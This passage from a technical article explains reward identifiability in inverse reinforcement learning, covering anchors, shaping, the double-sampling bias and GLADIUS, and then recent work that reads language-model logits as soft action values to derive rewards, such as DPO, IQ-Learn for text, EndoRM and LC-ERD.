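Everything on the right except $V$ is known, and the equation has the form of policy evaluation for an agent that always takes the anchor action, so it has a single solution. Adding $\log \pi(a \mid s)$ to $V(s)$ gives every action value, and applying the inverse Bellman operator to these values gives every reward.

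Suppose the softmax expert in the two-step example collects with probability 0.881 and continues with probability 0.714, and the observer knows that quitting is worth 0 and leaving is worth 1. The second state is then worth $0 - \log 0.119 = 2.127$, so the reward for collecting is $2.127 + \log 0.881 = 2$. The first state is worth $1 - \log 0.286 = 2.251$, and the action value of continuing is $2.251 + \log 0.714 = 1.914$. Subtracting the discounted value of the second state, 0.9 × 2.127, gives a reward of 0 for continuing, so the observer recovers every reward.

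Now suppose the observer wrongly sets the reward for quitting to 1. The observer then infers a reward of 3 for collecting and a value of 3.127 for the second state. Because the expert continues no more often than before, the observer also infers a reward of −0.9 for continuing, which offsets the second state's higher value. These rewards fit the original behaviour as well as the true ones do.

The error becomes visible when the transitions change. Suppose "continue" now reaches the second state only half the time and otherwise ends the episode. Under the true rewards, continuing is worth 0.45 × 2.127 = 0.957, slightly less than leaving, so the agent continues with probability 0.489. Under the misanchored rewards, continuing is worth −0.9 + 0.45 × 3.127 = 0.507, and the predicted probability is 0.379. Under the log-policy reward, the predicted probability stays at 0.714, because every state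 is worth zero whatever the transitions.

| | True rewards | Quit wrongly set to 1 | Rewards average zero in each state | Log-policy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | −1.25 |
| Continue | 0 | −0.9 | −0.05 | −0.34 |
| Collect | 2 | 3 | 1 | −0.13 |
| Quit | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2.13 |
| Probability of continuing, original transitions | 0.714 | 0.714 | 0.714 | 0.714 |
| Second state reached half the time | 0.489 | 0.379 | 0.600 | 0.714 |
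| Second state never reached | 0.269 | 0.130 | 0.475 | 0.714 |

Ng, Harada and Russell's bonus is harmless under any transitions because it depends on the state the agent actually reaches. The shaped reward here can predict badly because the observer has attached the −0.9 to the act of continuing. If it were a penalty for arriving in the second state, the agent would incur it only half the time, and the misanchored rewards would also predict 0.489. Continuing always led to the second state in the original data, so those data could not distinguish a penalty for continuing from a penalty for arriving.

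Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation that doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent. This holds for behaviour in the original environment, where any anchor value fits. For predictions after a change in transitions, however, the anchor is a factual claim about a reward. A wrong value can give wrong predictions, but the error matters only in states that the change makes easier or harder to reach. Setting "leave" to 5 instead of 1 would raise the inferred reward for continuing by 4 as well, but would not affect any prediction in the table, because no action leads back to the first state.

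### Other ways to fix the level

Van der Laan and colleagues generalise the anchor. Their normalisation assumes that the observer knows the average reward in each state under some reference policy $\nu$:

$$\sum_a \nu(a \mid s)\, r(s,a) = g(s).$$

Suppose the observer knows the average reward $g(s)$ under a policy $\nu$ in each state $s$. If $\nu$ always takes one action, this condition is an anchor, which fixes the reward of that action. If $\nu$ is uniform and $g$ is zero, the rewards in each state average zero, as in the third column of numbers in the table and in the least-norm version of inverse action-value iteration. To find the rewards, the observer computes the action values $q$ of $\nu$ for the reward $\log \pi - g$. The reward for an action is then $g(s)$ plus its $q$ minus the average of $q$ under $\nu$ in that state. The known averages can come from a separate experiment that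 records rewards while somebody follows $\nu$.

Restricting the form of the reward can also help identify it. If transitions are deterministic and the reward depends only on the state, a shaped reward must also be the same for every action in a state $s$, so $\Phi$ must have the same value at every state that can directly follow $s$. If the graph that links every two states with a common predecessor is connected, $\Phi$ is constant, and behaviour determines the reward up to a constant.

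Whether the links connect all the states can depend on small details. On a circular track with an even number of cells, an agent that must step left or right every time alternates between even and odd cells, so the links never join the two groups. With a discount factor of 0.9, lowering the reward of every even cell by 1 and raising that of every odd cell by 0.9 does not change the agent's behaviour. If the agent can also stay where it is, the links connect all the cells and the ambiguity disappears.

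Justin Fu and colleagues relied on a condition of this kind for adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a classifier with separate parts for the reward and the potential. Kuno Kim and colleagues published further conditions on the state graph in 2021, and Cao and colleagues generalised both sets of results. Kang shows that the guarantee for the adversarial method fails if the reward depends on actions, and that random transitions require a stronger condition. The reward in the two-step example must depend on actions. "Collect" and "quit" both end the episode, so an expert whose reward depended only on the state would choose them equally often, but the expert in the example chooses "collect" 88 per cent of the time.

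A third approach needs no known reward. Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can recover the reward up to a constant by watching experts who share that reward act under two sufficiently different sets of transitions or two different discount factors. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains this condition in terms of reward shaping. Identification fails if one potential in the first environment and another in the second can change the reward in the same way. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also studies experts who share a reward but face different environments.

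In the two-step example, the observer could watch the expert with the original door and with the one that works half the time. The difference in action value between continuing and leaving is 0.914 with the first door and −0.043 with the second. The rewards are the same in both cases, so the gap of 0.957 must come from the change in the chance of reaching the second state, and it equals 0.45 times that state's value. The observer can therefore correctly infer that the second state is worth 2.127, and from this the rewards for collecting and quitting. The observer also learns that the reward for continuing is 1 less than the reward for leaving. These two rewards could still both shift by the same amount, but this affects no prediction as long as nothing leads back to the first state.

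In practice, the environments must differ enough for the estimate to be precise. With 1,000 visits to the first state in each environment, the standard error of the second state's value would be about 0.2. If the second door worked 95 per cent of the time instead of 50 per cent, the observer would divide by 0.045 instead of 0.45, and the standard error would be about 2.2, which is larger than the value itself.

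### Estimating from recorded transitions

The identification theorems assume that the observer knows the transition probabilities. With many state variables, these may be harder to estimate than the reward. Adusumilli and Eckardt (2019), in *Temporal-Difference estimation of dynamic discrete choice models*, avoid estimating them when the reward is linear in known features. They start by writing each action value, as Hotz and Miller do, as feature expectations weighted by the unknown $\theta$ plus the expected value of later shocks.

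Each feature expectation is the expert's action-value function for a reward equal to one feature $f$. Adusumilli and Eckardt approximate it by a weighted sum of $k$ chosen basis functions, $\omega \cdot b(s,a)$, and find the weights that satisfy

$$\sum_{(s,a,s',a')} b(s,a)\big[\, f(s,a) + \gamma\, \omega \cdot b(s',a') - \omega \cdot b(s,a) \,\big] = 0,$$

where the sum runs over recorded pairs of consecutive steps. The square bracket is a temporal-difference error, as in Q-learning, with the expert's next action in place of the maximum. These are $k$ linear equations in $k$ unknowns. A similar set gives the shock term, and an ordinary logit then estimates $\theta$.

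With one basis function for every state and action, the answer is identical to Hotz and Miller's with transition probabilities estimated by counting. With fewer basis functions, the approximation error is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times that of the best possible weights. When states are continuous, errors in the estimated feature expectations carry over into the estimate of $\theta$ and slow its convergence. Adusumilli and Eckardt add a correction that cancels this effect to first order. They fit the basis-function weights on one half of the data and estimate $\theta$ on the other. The error in $\theta$ then shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, as it would in a simple parametric model.

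Kang warns that temporal-difference updates can diverge when applied to the anchor equation, for the same reason as in the one-weight example of deep Q-learning. The equation follows an agent that always takes the anchor action, while the data come from an expert that often takes other actions. The warning applies less to the 2019 formulation, whose equations follow the expert's own choices. Adusumilli and Eckardt prove that their linear system has a solution with probability approaching 1 as the data grow. The method is still restricted to linear rewards and a limited set of basis functions.

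### The double-sampling bias

A neural network could represent Q without those restrictions. The likelihood of the expert's choices would determine the differences between action values, and a squared Bellman error at the anchor action, where the reward is known, would fix their level. The difficulty is that this error contains an average over next states, and the record usually shows only one next state for each visit. Putting that single state in place of the average gives

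$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a))^2\big] = \big(r + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')] - Q(s,a)\big)^2 + \gamma^2\, \mathrm{Var}\big(V(s')\big).$$

The extra variance depends on Q, so a learner can reduce the loss by giving the possible next states more similar values, and more data does not fix this. An unbiased estimate of the square of the expected error would need two independent next states from the same state and action, which is why researchers call this the double-sampling problem. Adusumilli and Eckardt's equations avoid it because they do not square the error.

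The bias can be large. In the example of the door that works half the time, suppose the observer knows that continuing and quitting both have a reward of 0. Even at the true action values, the sampled squared error for "continue" is 0.92, because the next state is worth either 2.127 or 0. Lowering the value of the second state reduces this error but makes the value of quitting wrong. If the loss weights each action by its frequency, the error in quitting adds little to the loss, because the expert quits in only 3 per cent of episodes. Even with unlimited data, the learned action value for quitting is then −1.64, and the inferred rewards for collecting and leaving are 0.36 and 0.26 instead of 2 and 1.

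### GLADIUS

Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, remove the bias with a second network, $\zeta(s,a)$, which learns to predict the soft value of the next state. The average squared error of the best such prediction is exactly the variance, so their method, GLADIUS, subtracts it:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum \Big( -\log \pi_Q(a \mid s) + \mathbf{1}[a = a_s]\Big\{ \big(r(s,a_s) + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a)\big)^2 - \gamma^2 \big(V(s') - \zeta(s,a)\big)^2 \Big\}\Big).$$

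The indicator $\mathbf{1}[a = a_s]$ is 1 when the expert took the anchor action and 0 otherwise. GLADIUS alternates between a gradient step that improves $\zeta$'s predictions on all recorded transitions and one that changes $Q$ to lower the loss above. After training, $Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\zeta(s,a)$ gives the reward for each action without a transition model. If transitions are deterministic, the variance is zero and the method doesn't need $\zeta$ to train $Q$.

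Kang and colleagues prove that the loss, though not convex in the network's weights, satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, meaning that the squared gradient norm is at least proportional to the gap between the current loss and its minimum. Gradient descent can therefore stall only at a global minimum. If the network can represent the true Q, the error in Q shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$ with the number of samples $N$, and at best as $T^{-1/4}$ with the number of gradient steps $T$.

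The proof assumes that small changes in the weights can move the network's outputs independently at every state in the data. Linear models with enough independent features satisfy this, as do wide enough neural networks. The assumption requires at least as many weights as there are outputs across those states.

Kang and colleagues tested GLADIUS on a simulated version of Rust's bus problem. Maintenance costs 1 per unit of mileage, replacing the engine costs 5, and mileage rises by 1 to 4 units a month. The table shows the average percentage error of the inferred rewards, weighted by how often the expert visits each state. SAmQ, another method from economics, groups similar states before solving for their values.

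| Method | 50 buses | 1,000 buses | 5,000 buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLADIUS | 3.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Rust's method, given the transitions and the form of the costs | 3.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| SAmQ | 4.9 | 1.6 | out of memory |
| Behavioural cloning | 81 | 72 | 46 |
| IQ-Learn | 114 | 113 | 119 |

IQ-Learn's error does not fall with more data, as expected when a method's objective contains no anchor. More data makes its estimate of the expert's policy more precise but cannot correct the level of the values.

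GLADIUS also beat Rust's method, which is more surprising because Rust's method had the true transitions and the correct form of the costs. Kang and colleagues attribute this to the weighting, since the expert usually replaces the engine early and most of the data therefore come from mileages of 1 to 5. In the records, the expert never chose maintenance at a mileage of 10. The true reward for it there is −10, which Rust's method estimated as −10.12 and GLADIUS as −9.36. Knowing the form of the costs would help predict how long the manager would keep engines if replacements became more expensive, because that prediction depends on the rewards at high mileages like this one.

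They then added irrelevant variables to the state, each with about 20 possible values. With 1,000 buses, GLADIUS's error rose from 1.2 per cent with two extra variables to 11.4 per cent with 100, while SAmQ could not run with 20 or more. GLADIUS performed well in a state space far too large to tabulate, but the convergence proof does not cover this result, because the Q-network had only two hidden layers of ten units and far fewer weights than there were distinct states in the data.

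Kang and colleagues argue that imitation alone does not require the Bellman term, because the likelihood already determines the policy. Their results on three control tasks mostly support this, though the differences were small. On Lunar Lander, GLADIUS scored slightly higher than behavioural cloning with one or three demonstrations and slightly lower with seven.

### Predictions that need no anchor

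An observer without a reliable anchor can still compare policies. Along any trajectory, the discounted shaping terms cancel except for $-\Phi(s_0)$, the potential of the starting state. Shaping changes the value of every policy by this same amount, so the differences between policy values remain correct. Van der Laan and colleagues use this to compare policies with the log-policy reward. In the two-step example, always leaving is worth 1 and always continuing and collecting is worth 1.8. Under the log-policy reward, the values are −1.25 and −0.45, but the difference is still 0.8.

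Because of the same cancellation, some predictions of how the expert itself would respond to a change remain correct. The table compares the probability of continuing predicted under the true rewards with that predicted under the log-policy reward.

| Change | True rewards | Log-policy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting is forbidden | 0.269 | 0.269 |
| Leaving earns a bonus of 1 | 0.479 | 0.479 |
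| The reward for leaving doubles | 0.479 | 0.897 |
| The discount factor falls to 0.5 | 0.516 | 0.714 |
| The second state is reached half the time | 0.489 | 0.714 |

Removing actions or adding a known amount to a reward leaves the shaping terms intact, so every reward that explains the original behaviour leads to the same prediction of behaviour after the change. The known amount must be in units of the noise scale, so predicting the effect of a tax in kroner also requires the exchange rate between money and reward. A proportional change to one reward is different because its size depends on the reward's unknown level. Doubling the true reward for leaving raises it from 1 to 2, but doubling the log-policy reward for leaving lowers it from −1.25 to −2.5. Predicting behaviour after a change to the transitions or the discount factor generally requires an anchor or a similar assumption.

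Van der Laan and colleagues also show how to attach confidence intervals to such estimates. The targets depend only on the log-policy and the transitions, which flexible machine learning methods can estimate. Using those estimates directly would bias the result, so the method adds a correction based on how sensitive the target is to small errors in each estimate, computed on trajectories not used for fitting. If the initial estimates converge fast enough, the final estimate is approximately normal in large samples and has the smallest variance any regular estimator can achieve. The theory requires every action to have a probability safely above zero, since the logarithm of a very small probability is hard to estimate.

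These intervals account for sampling error but not for errors in the assumptions. In the two-step example, the interval for the collecting reward would be centred near 2 with the correct anchor and near 3 if the observer had wrongly set quitting to 1, but it would be equally narrow in both cases.

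## Language models read as action-value functions, 2024 to 2026

A language model that predicts human writing is a behavioural clone of its writers. As with any clone, its log-probabilities are a reward that explains the writers' behaviour. Since 2024, several groups have tried to extract more information from these models by treating the raw scores behind the probabilities as soft action values. If those scores were the writers' true values, an existing model would contain a reward for good writing, and developers could use it to train new models without paying people to rate responses.

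### Text as a decision process

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) treat this as a decision process. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token. The episode ends when the model writes a special end token.

Appending a token always has the same result, so the inverse Bellman operator needs no average over next states, and the double-sampling bias disappears. Because every text ends, the discount factor can be 1. The soft Bellman equation becomes

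$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)},$$

with a value of zero after the end token. Under softmax choice, $\log \pi(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, and substituting for $Q$ gives

$$\log \pi(a \mid s) = r(s,a) + V(s') - V(s).$$

A token's log-probability is its reward plus the change in state value that it causes. A writer may begin a sentence with "although" because of the clause it leads to, not because the word has any merit of its own. Over a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$, the intermediate values cancel:

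$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_t r(s_t,a_t) - V(x).$$

### Logits as soft action values

To choose a token, a language model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues pointed out that this is softmax choice with logits in place of action values. Subtracting the log-sum-exp of the next position's logits from a token's logit gives a reward, and the logits are the soft action values for that reward. They also proved that rewards and soft action values correspond one to one in this setting, even without discounting.

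The claim is true of every language model, including one with random weights, because the inverse Bellman operator gives a reward for any scores at all. Whether that reward means anything depends on the training. Rafailov and colleagues were mainly interested in direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt and a record of which one people preferred. DPO compares the model with a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and a constant $\beta$ sets the cost of departing from it. The identity becomes

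$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + V(s') - V(s).$$

DPO assumes that the probability that people prefer one response to another depends on the difference between the responses' total rewards. Both responses start from the same prompt, so the state values cancel and DPO can train on log-probabilities alone. People's preferences add evidence about which responses are better, but not about the state values.

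Rafailov and colleagues tested a DPO model with 2.8 billion parameters on summaries of Reddit posts. In one summary of a post about a job offer, they changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the job from entry level to management. The left side of the identity was low for the altered tokens and changed little elsewhere. They gave this example as an illustration and not as a measurement.

They also tried beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial responses at each step. The identity makes the log-probability of a partial response equal to its reward so far, plus the value of the state it has reached, minus the prompt's value. Searching for probable text therefore means searching for high reward and a good state to continue from. Using five beams raised the model's win rate by 10 to 15 per cent. Using more made the summaries much longer and lowered the win rate, which they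 interpret as over-optimisation of an imperfect reward.

### Equal probabilities, different rewards

Adding the same constant to every logit at one position doesn't change the probabilities or the training loss, just as with a classifier's scores. But it lowers the implied reward for the previous token by that constant and raises the implied reward for whichever token comes next by the same amount.

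For example, suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, "not", "bad" and the end token. Asked about a film, the model generates them in that order, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. In one version of the model, every logit equals the token's log-probability, so every state value is zero. Another version adds 2 to all three logits at the second position, which changes those for "bad", "not" and the end token from −0.22, −2.30 and −2.30 to 1.78, −0.30 and −0.30. Both sets of logits give probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1.

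| | "not" | "bad" | End token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | −0.69 | −0.22 | −0.11 | −1.02 |
| Reward from the original logits | −0.69 | −0.22 | −0.11 | −1.02 |
| Reward from the shifted logits | −2.69 | 1.78 | −0.11 | −1.02 |

The shifted logits make "not" look like a serious mistake and "bad" look like an excellent choice. More training text would not help decide between the two versions, because both predict all text equally well.

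The totals agree because the extra 2 is added once and subtracted once. For two responses to the same prompt, the difference in total reward always equals the difference in log-probability, whatever has been added to the logits. Differences between the logits at one position also stay the same. The rewards for individual tokens can change, and so can comparisons between responses to different prompts, because each total includes the value of its own prompt.

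An anchor action, meaning one whose reward is known in every state, would fix the levels. The end token could serve as one if its reward were known everywhere, because it is available in every state and nothing follows it. The value of each state would then be the reward for ending there minus the log-probability of ending there. In the example, a reward of 0 for stopping after "not" would make that state worth 2.30. But stopping there leaves the answer unfinished, so the reward should presumably be lower than for stopping after "not bad", and nobody has a list of the correct rewards for stopping.

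Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge the free shift and prove that it doesn't affect the preferences that DPO models. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) includes the shift in its result that a fine-tuned model's logits equal the action values plus an unknown function of the state. The paper then adds an assumption so that it can use the log-sum-exp of the logits as a state value.

### Training on text with a reward penalty

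Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, constrained the state values during fine-tuning. They adapted IQ-Learn to text and minimised, over the tokens in the demonstrations,

$$-\log \pi(a \mid s) + \lambda\big(\log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma V(s')\big)^2.$$

The first term is the usual next-token loss. The second penalises the square of the implied reward (the expression in brackets), as in the regularised cloning from which Reddy and colleagues derived SQIL. Training starts from the logits of an existing model. Wulfmeier and colleagues note that the state values in those logits "can be arbitrarily inaccurate" and rely on further training to correct them.

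They tested T5 models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters on school maths problems and news summaries. The penalty improved performance slightly and made the responses more varied. They also fine-tuned a small PaLM 2 model to translate English into German. When they chose the penalty strength on separate development data, the model's test score rose from 32.3 to 34.6 BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations.

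Learning from its own attempts as well as the demonstrations helped the T5 model less than it had helped IQ-Learn's simulated robots. The model's output became more varied, but its maths barely improved. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest that this is because a wrong token stays in the text, so the model cannot return to the state before the mistake. In a small artificial problem, learning from its own attempts raised an agent's success rate by over 11 per cent when it could return to earlier states, but made little difference when it could not.

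They then checked whether the implied rewards were informative by measuring the rank correlation, across the models' generated responses, between total implied reward and a standard measure of quality.

| Task | Measure of quality | IQ-Learn | Next-token loss only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | word overlap with a reference | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| Translation | BLEU | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| Maths problems | correct answer | 0.17 | −0.02 |

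The near-zero correlations in the last column are expected given the free shift. The test ranks responses to many prompts, so the arbitrary value of each prompt can outweigh differences in quality. The IQ-Learn models in this test also trained on some of their own output, which Wulfmeier and colleagues found important for consistent correlations. The IQ-Learn models' rewards are clearly more useful, but the penalty still determines their levels.

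### Rewards from existing models

In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) applied the inverse Bellman operator directly to a model's logits, with no extra training, and called the result the endogenous reward. They argue that next-token training maximises the IQ-Learn objective without its penalty, so the logits are a solution to an inverse reinforcement learning problem. A later survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), reports that the logits represent "the optimal Q-function" for this objective, but the shifted logits in the example would be equally optimal.

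Li, Xu and colleagues accept that nobody can recover the true reward this way, even with perfect knowledge of the writers' policy. Their first theorem therefore concerns predicted preferences between two responses to the same prompt. If the writers are softmax agents and the model's log-probability for every token is within $\epsilon$ of theirs, then the predicted chance of preferring one response is off by at most $\epsilon H/2$, where $H$ is the number of tokens. The bound is weak for long texts. With 500 tokens, it is below 1, the largest possible error, only if $\epsilon$ is below 0.004.

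A second theorem bounds how far a model falls short of the writers. The bound grows with $H^2$ for the original model, but only in proportion to $H$ for a model trained on its own endogenous reward. Because these are only upper bounds, the theorem doesn't guarantee that this training will improve a particular model. The endogenous reward of a whole response is its log-probability plus a constant that depends on the prompt, so maximising it means finding the most probable response.

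Their method, EndoRM, used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to pick the better of two responses in the RM-Bench benchmark. The comparison included reward models trained on preferences and a "generative verifier", which asks the same Qwen model whether a response is good and uses the probability that it answers yes. The table shows the percentage of correct choices. The last column averages over three levels of difficulty.

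| Method | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EndoRM | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 70.2 |
| Skywork, trained reward model | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B, trained reward model | 71.2 | 59.8 | 59.4 | 87.5 | 69.5 |
| Generative verifier | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 | 64.6 |

EndoRM matched the best trained model on average because it did so well on chat. In maths and code, it was only slightly better than guessing. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already gone through instruction tuning, so the test does not show how much of the reward comes from pretraining.

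State values normally cancel when two responses to the same prompt are compared, but they don't cancel in the reported scores because Li, Xu and colleagues gave later tokens less weight. They multiplied the weight by 0.93 or 0.95 at each step, with a minimum of 0.03 on RM-Bench. With a factor of 0.95, "not bad" scores −1.00 with the original logits and −1.10 with the shifted ones. A competing response that didn't begin with "not" and scored −1.05 would lose to it with the original logits but beat it with the shifted ones.

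EndoRM's accuracy may therefore depend on levels that the training loss doesn't determine. Those levels might still happen to be informative because of how the network learned. A comparison with equally weighted log-probabilities, without the state values, would help to settle this, but the published tests don't include one.

Li, Xu and colleagues also used the reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems by reinforcement learning, and its average score on five maths benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8. They compared the trained model only with the model before this training, so the experiment does not show whether another reward would have worked as well.

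### Leaving out the state values

*Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by using log-probabilities as rewards. The method starts from a model that has had supervised fine-tuning, which is further next-token training on good responses. One of the paper's theorems bounds the error in the inferred reward by the error in the occupancy measure. The theorem requires a strongly convex penalty, so it doesn't apply to ordinary fine-tuning, which has none.

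Their training algorithm, REINFORCE, raises or lowers the probability of each token according to the total reward from that token onward. Replacing the implied rewards with log-probabilities changes this total by the value of the current state. That value doesn't depend on which token the model picks, so the replacement doesn't change the average update.

Log-probabilities used as rewards are never positive, so each extra token can only lower the total, and a model that maximises that total learns to stop early. Li, Vu and colleagues therefore subtract the log-probability that the same model gave each token halfway through fine-tuning, which makes the reward high for tokens that became more likely during the second half.

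They fine-tuned four pretrained models on 100,000 demonstrations and then trained them further with this reward on the same prompts. GPT-4o compared each model's responses before and after this further training. The table shows win rates on the AlpacaEval benchmark, where 50 per cent would mean no improvement. GSIL is another method that learns only from demonstrations.

| Model | GSIL | Full method | With state values | Without the halfway model |
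|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 58.1 | 60.6 | 58.8 | 49.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 56.2 | 57.3 | 55.0 | 46.6 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 59.2 | 61.0 | 53.9 | 44.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 60.3 | 66.7 | 63.5 | 50.6 |

Restoring the state values made the results worse for all four models, which Li, Vu and colleagues attribute to noise in those values. Discounting later rewards also made them worse. The method can improve results even if the logits are not the writers' true action values, because its best version ignores the logits' levels.

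Log-probabilities still measure how likely a text is, not how good it is. A common mistake in the training text may get a higher reward than a rare correct answer, and Li, Xu and colleagues warn that training on the endogenous reward could amplify a model's biases. In *LC-ERD*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism about mathematical reasoning, where a plausible step may be invalid. For each problem, their method samples 64 solutions and keeps those that pass a check at the end. It then adds a reward for moving closer to the token choices in those solutions. The state values cancel out of the final formula, leaving log-probabilities and this extra term.

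They compared it with EndoRM and DPO on Qwen2.5-72B. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in MATH, a set of competition problems, and BBH, a set of varied reasoning tasks.

| Method | MATH | MATH, hardest level | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 46.2 | 38.5 | 64.2 |
| DPO | 48.5 | 40.2 | 66.8 |
| EndoRM | 53.9 | 44.1 | 71.5 |
| LC-ERD | 65.2 | 58.1 | 82.4 |

EndoRM's gain of 7.7 points on MATH suggests that a reward from a model's own logits can help a much larger model than the one originally tested. LC-ERD's check supplies information about correctness that the logits may not contain, so its further gain is not evidence for better action values. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra reward term, the MATH score fell to 58.4.
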